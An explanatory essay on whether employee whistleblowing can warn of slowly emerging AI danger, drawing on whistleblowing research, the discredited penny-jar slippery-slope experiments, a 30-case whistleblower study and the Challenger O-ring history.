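# Can employee whistleblowing give early warning of slowly emerging AI danger?

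## What is whistleblowing, and what slow dangers could it reveal?

Whistleblowing is when a current or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing or danger in it to someone who may be able to act on it. A nurse who tells a health inspector that her hospital reuses disposable needles is a whistleblower, and so is an accountant who takes evidence of fraud past his manager to the board. People have long blown the whistle in industries such as aerospace and finance. In 2024, current and former staff of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence publicly asked for more freedom to warn about risks. Some of those risks may build up gradually, through small cuts in testing or small improvements from one AI system to the next, without an accident or crime that would draw attention to them. How much early warning employees can give depends on whether they notice and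 report such gradual changes or mostly report clear misconduct.

### Definition and forms

Research on whistleblowing usually starts from a 1985 definition by two American management scholars, Near and Miceli. *Organizational Dissidence* defines whistleblowing as disclosure by an organization's former or current members, to people or bodies that may be able to do something about it, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers". The whistleblower may stay anonymous, and may even hold a job that requires her to report, such as internal auditor, but she does not have the authority to stop the practice herself.

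Near and Miceli used "illegitimate" to mean outside what members and society accept that an organisation may do. This boundary matters a good deal for slow change because that acceptance can shift. Some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, until employees refused to put up with it. Near and Miceli treated merely suggesting improvements to practices one dislikes as a different form of dissent from whistleblowing. A researcher who thinks her company should test its AI models for longer could fall into either category.

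The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) likewise limits whistleblowing to "illegal or unethical activities". Both definitions assume that somebody is doing something wrong, but a danger can exist without any wrongdoing. The US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone broke a rule. For questions about early warning, the definition of whistleblowing needs to include such disclosures too.

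An internal report goes to someone inside the organisation, such as a manager, a hotline or the board. An external report goes to a regulator, a legislature, the press or the public. Some scholars reserve the term whistleblowing for external reports. Near and Miceli included both, because a complaint to anyone may threaten the organisation by showing that somebody knows of the wrongdoing and means to stop it. They cite case studies in which most corporate whistleblowers saw themselves as loyal employees, complained internally, were rebuffed and punished, and only then went outside. If that pattern is general, the public record consists mainly of complaints that failed internally.

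A leak is the unauthorised passing of non-public material to an outsider, usually a journalist and usually in secret. It counts as whistleblowing when the material exposes wrongdoing or danger and the leaker wants someone to act on it, so leaking a product's launch date does not count. Near and Miceli use the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (objecting). An employee who resigns and publishes the reasons does both, and the published reasons contain the warning.

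### Terms from AI development

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, programs that can write, code and analyse across many subjects. They test their models before or after release through evaluations, which are systematic assessments of what a model can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it might have.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Typically, if a model reaches a threshold the company set in advance, such as a level of help it could give someone making a biological weapon, the company must add certain protections or hold the model back. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to a key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many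 of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. The more common definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer to count any model that staff use for sensitive work, such as AI research, evaluations or producing training data, even if customers can use it too. Their broader definition is more useful for considering what staff might witness.

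AI companies can use a model internally well before the public knows about it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). During those six weeks, the people best placed to notice what it could do were mostly Anthropic staff. The gap varies between models. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months, while contractors safety-tested GPT-5 for only three weeks. Some models may never be released. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters of the public product and so show more plainly what a model will do.

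Regulators get only a partial view of this. A California law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, but Charnock and Moreno's group point out that it does not specify which facts about internal deployment a company must disclose. They would have companies report, among other things, how long models run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Both can change gradually, and employees could observe the change.

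### Three things an insider could report

Discrete wrongdoing is an identifiable act that breaks a law, a rule or a stated commitment at a definite time. In an invented example, a company commits in its safety framework to finish a biological-weapons evaluation before any release. The evaluation is half done on the planned launch day, but a manager signs a form certifying that it is complete. An engineer who has the form and the unfinished test log can name the rule, the day and the person, and anyone who compares the two documents can check her claim.

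Erosion of safety practice is a gradual decline in testing, staffing, review or caution in which each step looks acceptable. In another invented case, human experts at a company read every change that an AI model proposes to the code for training its successor. As the changes multiply, the experts move to reading one in five. A few months later they read only the changes that a second AI model has flagged as odd. Each step has a sensible reason, such as a backlog or a good record so far, and the company's framework sets no minimum for human review. After a year the experts read almost none of the changes, although nobody ever decided that they should stop.

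Gradual capability gain is growth in what AI systems can do through small steps, none of which marks the arrival of danger. In another invented example, researchers hand experiments to an internal model. In January it works for about ten minutes before someone has to correct it, by early summer for an hour, and by December for most of a working day. No version differs much from the one before, and every evaluation score stays under the company's threshold. Yet in December the model can do things unattended that would have alarmed the same researchers in January.

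The false certificate easily meets the 1985 definition. The fading review meets it only if an observer regards the end result as illegitimate, and her colleagues may regard that result as efficiency. The improving model involves no misconduct, and the company sees it as a success. It can still fall within Near and Miceli's scheme, which includes wrongful outcomes that result from inaction. An employee could then report that management saw the growth, or could have seen it, and did nothing to match it.

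### Why reports from staff look attractive, and why that is a hypothesis

An if-then rule covers only the dangers its drafters foresaw. If danger comes from an ability that nobody thought to measure, or from several abilities that each stay below their thresholds, the rule does not require the company to respond. Erosion makes this worse, because a company that cuts back its evaluations is less likely to notice when a threshold has been crossed. An employee can report any concern at any time, without waiting for a preset trigger. She can report a trend that she can describe but not yet measure, or a safeguard that is still official policy but is no longer followed.

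Staff also know things that outsiders do not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that AI companies hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Two of its historical cases from older industries involve slow dangers. Tobacco manufacturers privately funded research that reinforced the link between smoking and ill health while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections uncertain. These cases support the idea that insiders can see a slow harm early. But that knowledge does not necessarily lead to a warning, since in the tobacco case the information eventually came out through litigation.

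Before today's AI companies became prominent, Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed whistleblower protection as a way to counter trade secrecy over biased algorithms. She was concerned with harms that the affected person cannot detect alone, such as when a woman is never shown a job advertisement. Slow change inside an AI laboratory is similarly hidden from outsiders.

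Existing company channels are not necessarily this open-ended. The safety framework of xAI, which develops the Grok models, lets employees report concerns about "noncompliance" anonymously inside the company and approach government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". Neither phrase describes a review process that weakens over a year or a model that improves slightly each month. The framework also provides for surveys of what employees expect of future AI capabilities, which comes closer to an open-ended channel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 75% for a culture of speaking up but noted how little detail it contained.

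The idea that staff can detect slow danger remains a hypothesis, because the features that let such danger escape a preset trigger may also keep people from noticing or reporting it. Near and Miceli proposed that observers report more often when they can verify the activity, when it seems clearly wrong, when they know where to complain, and when it looks serious or keeps recurring. Of these conditions, only recurrence obviously favours a report about erosion. Data from the same period are consistent with their proposal. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that witnesses were more likely to report when they had convincing evidence and the wrongdoing was serious. This is a correlation among people who already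 believed they had seen wrongdoing, so it leaves out anyone who lived through a slow decline without recognising it as wrong. Psychologists have since run experiments on that recognition step.

### The four links of a warning

A warning about slow change has to pass four links, and a break at any of them stops it:

- someone sees the change
- that person judges it serious
- she dares to speak, and the law and her contracts allow it
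- her warning reaches a receiver who acts

The list adapts Near and Miceli's model, a sequence of four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrongful and then whether to report it; the organisation decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the reporter. The model starts with an observer who has already noticed the activity. That suits a false certificate, but people may not notice a gradual change. In the invented case of the fading code review, an engineer who joins when people read one code change in five has never known the original standard, and a colleague in another team may never learn that the standard has dropped.

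People can see every change accurately and still find nothing to report if they judge each one against the recent past instead of the original standard, a habit known as the shifting baseline.

Employees are less likely to report a danger if they expect to be punished for it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that 57–67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm for having reported, and that 13% of cases involved death threats. Fear of retaliation discouraged the whistleblower in over 40% of cases. The sample is small and includes only people who eventually spoke up, so it cannot show how many others stayed silent out of fear. Legal protections may also be too narrow. The AI employees who signed the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* objected that ordinary protections focus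 on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The receiver also affects whether employees report at all. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli discuss, about 80% said the prospect that a report would have an effect was one of their two main motives, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli suggest that expecting a report to have an effect may be a necessary condition for reporting, because someone who expects nothing to change has no reason to weigh the risks. If an employee worried about a slow trend can't think of a regulator or director who would act on it, she may decide not to report it before she considers retaliation.

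An example with invented numbers shows how the links combine. Suppose an employee has an 80% chance of seeing a change, a 50% chance of then judging it serious, a 30% chance of then speaking and a 50% chance that the receiver acts. Her warning has a 6% chance of success (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5). Twenty such employees, each independent of the others, would have a 71% chance of at least one success. Colleagues are rarely independent, though. If all twenty rely on one receiver, who acts on any warning or on none, the figure falls to 46%. If they also share a single judgement of what counts as serious, it falls to about 25%, and adding staff cannot raise it above that. Slow change makes a shared judgement likely, because colleagues who went through the same small steps compare each new one with the same recent past.

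## Do employees notice and report slow slippage as readily as a clear breach?

A shifting baseline can hide a large change. Suppose an AI company runs a 100-hour safety test on its newest model, and every month a manager trims 4% off its current length to save time. After 24 months the test lasts about 37.5 hours (100 × 0.96²⁴). An engineer who compares each month only with the previous one never sees a loss above 4%, although the test is now 62% shorter than it was at the start.

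The cuts also get smaller in absolute terms as the test gets shorter, and the 24th removes only about an hour and a half. The test drops below half its original length in month 17, but that month's cut is still 4%. If the company told staff to question any monthly cut above 10%, they would never have to question one. If it told them to question a total reduction of more than 10% from the original 100 hours, they would have to speak up in the third month, when the test is down to about 88 hours.

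The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the shifting baseline in 1995. He argued that each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, so no generation saw the whole decline. Staff turnover can have the same effect within a company, only faster. An engineer who joins in month 12 finds a test of about 61 hours and has no reason to think it was ever longer. By month 24 the test is 39% shorter than when she joined, and she may notice that change but not the one before she arrived.

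A good memory doesn't solve the problem if the figures also vary for ordinary reasons. Suppose machine failures and scheduling typically make the test run about five hours long or short each month (a standard deviation of five hours). Even when nobody cuts anything, the difference between two neighbouring months then has a standard deviation of about seven hours (5 × √2), so a four-hour cut doesn't stand out. The difference between the start and month 12 is about 39 hours, more than five times that standard deviation, so anyone who had both figures would see the drop.

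Attentive people could overlook a slow decline because they have no earlier figure to compare with. Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that people become more tolerant of others' bad behaviour when it worsens in small steps. This claim matters more for whistleblowing, because it would mean that observers with all the information might still not object.

### The penny-jar experiments

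*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four laboratory experiments that seemed to confirm the stronger claim, and many discussions of slow misconduct rely on them. Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper in 2025 after a replication failed, so the results below are what the paper reported, not a reliable account of how people behave. The design is still useful because it shows what a test of the idea has to separate.

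Gino and Bazerman began with an accountant who audits the same client every year. In one version, the client's books are clean for three years, but the client breaks the law in some areas in the fourth. In the other, the client stretches the rules a little in the second year and a little more in the third, then commits the same violations in the fourth. They predicted that the accountant would be less likely to refuse to sign off in the second version.

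To test this, they showed 76 people, most of them students, photographs of a jar of pennies. Participants first guessed the amount of money in 16 photographs. They then acted as approvers for 16 rounds. In each round, they saw a photograph with an estimate and either rejected the estimate or signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. Participants knew only that an estimate might come from the experimenter or from another participant. The researchers supplied all the estimates in these rounds, but used real participants' guesses in another 16 rounds so that this description was true.

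The jar always held about $10. Half of the participants, the abrupt group, saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then estimates of about $14 from round 11 on. The gradual group saw estimates that rose by roughly 40 cents a round from round 2 and also reached $14 in round 11. From round 11 to round 16 both groups saw the same pictures with the same false estimates, so any difference in their approvals had to come from what they had seen in earlier rounds.

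The pay gave approvers a reason to accept false estimates. An approver earned 4% of every estimate she approved and nothing for one she rejected. In 10% of rounds the computer checked the estimate, and she lost $5 if she had approved one that was off by more than 10%. Approving a $14 estimate that she knew was off by that much would therefore earn her 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, an average gain of about six cents. Gino and Bazerman wanted to imitate the position of auditors, who profit from pleasing their clients and risk a penalty if they let too much pass.

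Over the last six rounds, the gradual group approved 52% of the false estimates and the abrupt group 24%. In round 11 the figures were 26% and 3%. By round 16 they had risen to 61% and 37%, so many people in the abrupt group also came to accept an estimate they had at first rejected. Gino and Bazerman thought these participants might have got used to the false estimates or started to doubt their own judgement.

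They then varied the task to find out why the groups differed. The table gives the share of false estimates that each group approved from round 11 on.

| Study | Participants | How approvers earned money | Gradual group | Abrupt group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of approved estimates, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | As in Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | As in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
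| 3, without incentives | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

Study 2 tested whether approvers had come to believe the false estimates. After round 12, participants guessed the amount in the jar themselves and were paid only if they came within 10% of the truth. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23. If these numbers were sound, they would show that slow inflation had shifted people's own beliefs by only about a dollar, and that some had approved $14 estimates they did not fully believe.

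Study 3 removed the financial reason to approve for half of the participants, and a smaller gap between the groups remained. The researchers also timed the decisions and had participants complete word fragments that could become either a word about dishonesty, such as "cheat", or a neutral one, such as "chime". The gradual group decided faster (5.6 seconds against 7.4) and produced fewer words about dishonesty (0.96 against 1.34 on average). Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that part of the effect happens without people being aware of it. In Study 4 the approvers earned money only for being right, but the gradual group still approved about one false estimate in five.

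Even at face value, these results don't show whether the gradual group became more tolerant because the steps were small or because it had seen more false estimates. With the 10% tolerance, an estimate for a $10 jar becomes false at about $11, and the gradual group's estimates passed that mark in round 4. By round 11 its members had already seen seven false estimates, while the abrupt group had seen none. A cleaner design would have included a group whose estimates jumped to $14 in round 4. The gradual group's faster decisions fit either explanation, since people usually decide faster when they have already dealt with a problem seven times.

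Participants also got no feedback, and few people know what $10 in pennies looks like. Someone who sees a series of rising estimates may reasonably take them as evidence of how much money is in the jar. That is different from tolerating misconduct, but the two can look alike in a workplace because a new employee often learns what counts as adequate testing by watching what her colleagues sign.

Study 2 also has a small discrepancy. Gino and Bazerman reported a statistical test of the approval rates on 200 decisions, but 74 people deciding twice would make 148. This may be a slip, and the gap between the groups would be statistically significant with either number.

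Gino and Bazerman did not know whether the observers failed to notice that the estimates were drifting, or noticed but did not see the drift as unethical. They left this question, which is central to employee warnings, for later research. A warning would fail at the seeing step in the first case and at the judging step in the second.

### The failed replication and the misconduct findings

Bazerman posted a statement dated 25 February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors account for the data behind their joint papers. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper, which repeated the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants, and that it did not confirm the original results. He had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them.

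His answers about the data matter nearly as much as the replication. He said that for all four studies, Gino had been involved in collecting the data, and that he had never had access to the raw data and did not have the data needed to reproduce the published results. His statement does not give the replication's sample size or the difference it found, so readers can't tell whether the gradual and abrupt groups behaved alike or differed by less than the original paper claimed.

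The misconduct findings against Gino concern other papers. In 2023 three behavioural scientists published four posts on their blog, Data Colada, each about suspect data in a study that Gino had co-written. The first post, *Clusterfake*, covered a study from a 2012 article on whether signing a form at the top makes people more honest. Harvard Business School, where Gino was a professor, had investigated separately. According to The Atlantic, the school's internal report concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in the four papers. Gino denies any wrongdoing. Harvard dismissed her in May 2025.

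Harvard's findings concerned four other papers, so they do not show that the penny-jar paper's data are false. But they remove the usual reason for trusting numbers that nobody else can check. Since a replication also failed, the 52% and 24% deserve almost no weight as estimates of what observers do.

One failed replication could be due to chance, but Bodenschatz and Walkowitz (2024) also found no general slippery-slope effect in a larger test with 681 participants, nine times as many as Study 1. If gradual change more than doubled people's tolerance, as the 2009 figures implied, a study of that size should easily detect it. A small effect, or one that appears only in certain people or situations, is harder to rule out.

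Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010) reported outcome bias, which means that people judge the same decision as less ethical when it happens to turn out badly. If the bias is real, it would help to explain silence about slipping safety practice, because for a long time nothing goes wrong and colleagues judge each shortcut by its harmless result. However, Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), including Bazerman, tried to repeat one of the paper's studies in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, and their main preregistered analysis, which they had fixed before seeing the data, did not confirm the original result.

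There is better evidence for an effect of repetition alone. In experiments on what psychologists call the moral repetition effect, people rate a wrongdoing as less unethical when they have come across it before. One experiment with about 1,000 online participants found the effect again. The tenth skipped test could therefore seem more acceptable than the first even if all ten were equally bad. Repetition could also explain a result like the one Gino and Bazerman reported, since their gradual group had seen more false estimates. Still, a somewhat milder rating in an online survey is only weak evidence that an employee would keep quiet.

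### Studies of people's own cheating

Much of the research on slippery slopes examines whether people who cheat a little go on to cheat more, rather than whether employees notice and report slow slippage. *Do Not Commit Evil Even if It is Small* (Ou, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reviews both this individual form and the form that arises between people. Writers on whistleblowing sometimes cite the two forms together, but a person who drifts into fraud, unlike a bystander, profits from each step and needs an excuse for it.

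Studies of people's own conduct have mixed results. In four multi-round experiments, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) found that people cheated more when the temptation grew gradually. They attributed this to moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of their own standards. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which repeated small transgressions could lead people to start cheating continuously. Gradual change, self-serving rewards and a sense of having been unfairly deprived of money made this shift more likely. Making participants more aware that they were acting in their own interest hindered it.

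Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite for bribery. In four studies, summarised in PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017), people were more likely to pay a bribe when the chance came suddenly than when they worked up to it gradually. People may need only one excuse to give in to a single large temptation, whereas a gradual path requires a fresh decision each time. This explanation would be compatible with the finding that small transgressions can become a habit, since a habit differs from a one-time temptation. But the result does show that gradual steps don't always weaken people's standards.

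These studies are still relevant to early warning, because the witnesses to a slow decline are often participants in it. The engineer who could report that human review has faded may be one of the people who stopped reading the code. A tester who could report the shrinking safety test may have proposed one of the cuts. If taking small steps lowers people's standards, a company could lose its best-informed witnesses even if bystanders still see the problem clearly. Participants also have more to lose by reporting, because any investigation would examine their own decisions.

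### What surveys of employees can measure

Laboratory approvers risk a few cents and never meet the person they reject. Surveys of real employees avoid that weakness, but they have trouble with slow change because they usually begin with a question about whether the respondent has seen wrongdoing. In a 2010 survey, the US Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees whether they had observed illegal or wasteful activity in the previous 12 months. Researchers who survey employees of private companies about workplace ethics also tend to ask first about observed misconduct and then whether the person reported it. Like the questionnaires that Miceli and Near analysed in 1985, these surveys miss anyone who lived through a decline without seeing it as wrong.

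Surveys that measure reporting only among employees who recognised a problem can make slow and sudden problems look more alike than they are. Suppose ten employees at a company come across a false safety certificate. All ten recognise it as wrong, and six report it. At the same company, 100 employees are present as human review gradually fades. Ten of them come to see this as wrong, and five of those report it. A survey would show reporting rates of 60% for the certificate and 50% for the review. As a share of everyone who was in a position to see the problem, the rates are 60% and 5%.

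The nearest thing in the survey literature to a test of slow slippage against a clear breach is a comparison of reporting by type of wrongdoing. *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (Near, Rehg, Van Scotter and Miceli, 2004) reports a survey of employees at a large military base. Employees who had observed mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report it than those who had observed stealing, waste, safety problems or discrimination.

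The list does not divide into clear breaches that employees report and slow ones that they let pass. Stealing, a very clear breach, is in the group that people reported less, while mismanagement, which is vague and often builds up over time, is in the group that they reported more. The categories describe the subject of the wrongdoing, not its pace, so a safety problem could be a fire exit that somebody locked this morning or ten years of neglected maintenance. The result does give reason to doubt that danger to life is enough by itself to make witnesses speak.

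Miceli and Near found that witnesses report more often when they have convincing evidence, which suggests one way that slow change would lower the reporting rate. A false certificate is evidence in itself, but to show that a test has shrunk by 62%, an employee needs its old and new lengths and an argument that the original length was necessary. Each monthly cut, on its own, is weak evidence of a small problem.

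### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, looks at people who did report. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic sources. The most common types of wrongdoing were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%).

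The cases seem to suggest that whistleblowers will report slow dangers. In 80% of them, the wrongdoing was ongoing. In the 19 ongoing cases for which Beri and Baker knew the end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years. The mean was about seven years because a few cases lasted much longer, including one of 26 years and one of 38. At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

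But wrongdoing can be ongoing without being gradual. A factory that dumps a barrel of solvent into a river every Friday for three years commits the same obvious offence about 150 times, and anyone who sees it on any Friday can recognise it. In a gradual decline, the early steps may be harmless, and no one can see the whole offence on a single day. Beri and Baker distinguish ongoing wrongdoing from one-off events but do not report how many of the ongoing cases gradually worsened, so most of the 80% could be repeated offences like the factory's.

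Long-running wrongdoing would dominate such a sample even if employees were no better at spotting it. If, for illustration, every offence had a 5% chance of being reported each month, an offence lasting one month would have a 5% chance of being reported, and one lasting three years would have an 84% chance (1 − 0.95³⁶). With equal numbers of one-month and three-year offences, about 94% of the reported cases would be the three-year ones.

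The one-year figure has a similar limit, because it is measured from when the whistleblower discovers the wrongdoing. In a gradual decline, the most important delay comes earlier, while people see the individual steps but don't yet see a problem. For the safety test that lost 4% a month, an employee who first worked out the total loss in month 24 and complained in month 25 would count as a fast reporter, even though she had worked alongside the problem for two years.

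At least 90% of the whistleblowers had what Beri and Baker call complete knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning they knew its general scope and nature. This is probably the sharpest difference between these cases and slow erosion in an AI company, where one person may know that the testing team has shrunk and another that reviews have become shorter, while nobody knows both. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers knew about the wrongdoing because they were complicit in it (Beri and Baker give a range because some cases were unclear), so taking part does not always silence a witness. But the 30 cases were all successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

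The first report also did not settle most cases. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside, but at least 83% eventually reported to an outside party. This is consistent with internal complaints often failing, and with older case studies of loyal employees who went public after being rebuffed. In at least 67% of cases, the organisation had already faced a whistleblower.

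Beri and Baker found that 20–30% of whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly and 43–57% suffered damage to their careers. Doubt that anyone would act on the report discouraged them in 40–83% of cases, and fear of losing social standing did so in 47–77%. An employee who complains about slow change has little reason to expect milder consequences. Her case is also weaker, because managers can more easily answer that every step was reasonable. If she weighs the risk against the chance of being heard, she has less reason to report a slow problem than a forged document.

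All of these figures come from people whose reports succeeded well enough to make them famous, a limit that Beri and Baker acknowledge. The sample leaves out employees who stayed silent, those whose complaints went nowhere, and those who never realised there was anything to report. It also leaves out slow declines that nobody reported, however many there were. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording rounds of failed complaints within each case and by looking at colleagues who knew and chose not to report. This helps with silence and rebuffs but not with failure to notice, because a colleague who never noticed would not appear in an interview or a news story as someone who had kept quiet.

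Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to named people making better stories. The lists may also favour clear breaches, even among the warnings people gave, because a forged record or a secret fund is easier to turn into news than a test that became shorter each month. Even if the 30 whistleblowers had been drawn at random from all whistleblowing cases, a share of 80% would be compatible with a true share of anywhere between about 63% and 90%.

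### What remains of the claim that people miss slow change

There is currently little evidence for the strong claim that observers are biased towards tolerating misconduct when it worsens in small steps. Its main experimental support is no longer reliable, and a much larger test found no general effect. Researchers have not shown the reverse either. Surveys and case studies would look much the same whether people are quite good at noticing gradual decline in general or only under some conditions, because these studies start with people who had already recognised something as wrong.

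A weaker version of this claim holds up better because it doesn't assume that employees are biased. People cannot compare today's practice with a standard they never knew or have forgotten, and small changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Even those who know the old standard may have no single act to report to a hotline.

The two versions call for different remedies. If employees don't know the old figure, a dated record of the original standard would let many of them see the problem. The engineer who joined in month 12 could look up the 100 hours and see that the test had lost most of its length. A record would help much less if employees know the old figure but have come to accept the new one, as in Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance. They would look at the two numbers and explain why the smaller one is fine.

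The weaker version also implies that some insiders should be better placed to notice slow slippage. Someone returning from six months of leave would see a 22% cut in the length of the safety test all at once. A recruit from a competitor arrives with that company's standard in mind, and an employee about to leave may look back over her whole time there. None of the studies above tested whether such people report more often.

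Researchers could test whether employees miss slow slippage or notice it and see no problem, without waiting for a scandal. They could ask staff at a company how long a given safety test ran two years ago and how long it runs now, then check the answers against the company's records. Staff who gave the wrong figures would have failed to notice the change. If they gave the right figures but saw no problem, the researchers would still have to find out whether the staff had good reasons or had got used to the change.

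## What did insiders do in aerospace as safety margins wore away?

Accident investigators can sometimes establish what staff knew about a slow decline, because they can demand old memos and question witnesses under oath. Several aerospace investigations have produced this kind of record. NASA, the US space agency, lost two space shuttles after years of flights with damage that the shuttles' designers had never meant to allow. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and in 2024 a panel blew out of another in flight.

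These records probably make warnings look better at predicting accidents than they are. After a disaster, investigators search the files for anyone who predicted it, but nobody searches as hard for worried memos about parts that never failed.

### Challenger's O-rings, 1977–1985

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. Neither Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, nor NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the work, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that when tests and flights produced burnt rings, both raised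 the amount of damage they called acceptable.

Some NASA engineers objected before any shuttle had flown. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly, though Thiokol's designers had expected it to close. That October Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief John Miller signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned that a leak could lead to "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

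On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Marshall relied on Thiokol's calculation that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and on a laboratory test in which an O-ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. That left a margin of about 5%, and the shuttle kept flying. Engineers later found that an O-ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, so the margin appeared to grow. Then, on a flight in April 1985, a primary O-ring in the nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed.

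The original standard allowed no erosion. Each new figure replaced the last as the point of comparison, so managers could describe damage as within experience even as it got worse. A commission member asked Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, whether NASA had responded to damage beyond its expected maximum by deciding that it could tolerate that too. Mulloy said that was correct.

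One of NASA's own precautions contributed to the ring damage. To check that the rings were in place, technicians blew pressurised air into each joint, and in early 1984 NASA raised the pressure for the main joints to 200 pounds per square inch from 50 or 100. The air punched holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas passed through them. During the first nine flights, inspectors had found one damaged ring in those joints. After the change, more than half of all missions had damage there. Mulloy and Thiokol's staff both understood the connection, but they kept the higher pressure because it made the check more reliable.

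Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the joints, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, on 31 July 1985, six months before the accident. He feared that a main joint could fail in the same way as the nozzle joint, causing "a catastrophe of the highest order", and asked for a dedicated team to fix the problem. Thiokol announced one on 20 August, a day after managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the seals were a critical problem but it was safe to keep flying.

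The team got little help. Boisjoly complained in October that management wasn't supporting it, and his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!". Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He told other members of the team but, as he later said to the commission, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." In December, at Marshall's request, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system while work on a solution continued. When a commissioner asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who had drafted the proposal, why he would close it at that point, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

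### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 Thiokol's engineers learned that the launch site would be near or below freezing the next morning. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had come back with soot behind a primary O-ring. They advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the rest of the call from testimony.

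George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly couldn't, and said only that the cold took the rings away from "goodness" in the data they had.

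Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended a launch. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had to prove that the motor would fail, and he had not noticed the change. The two most senior officials in the launch chain, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, did not hear about the argument before the launch.

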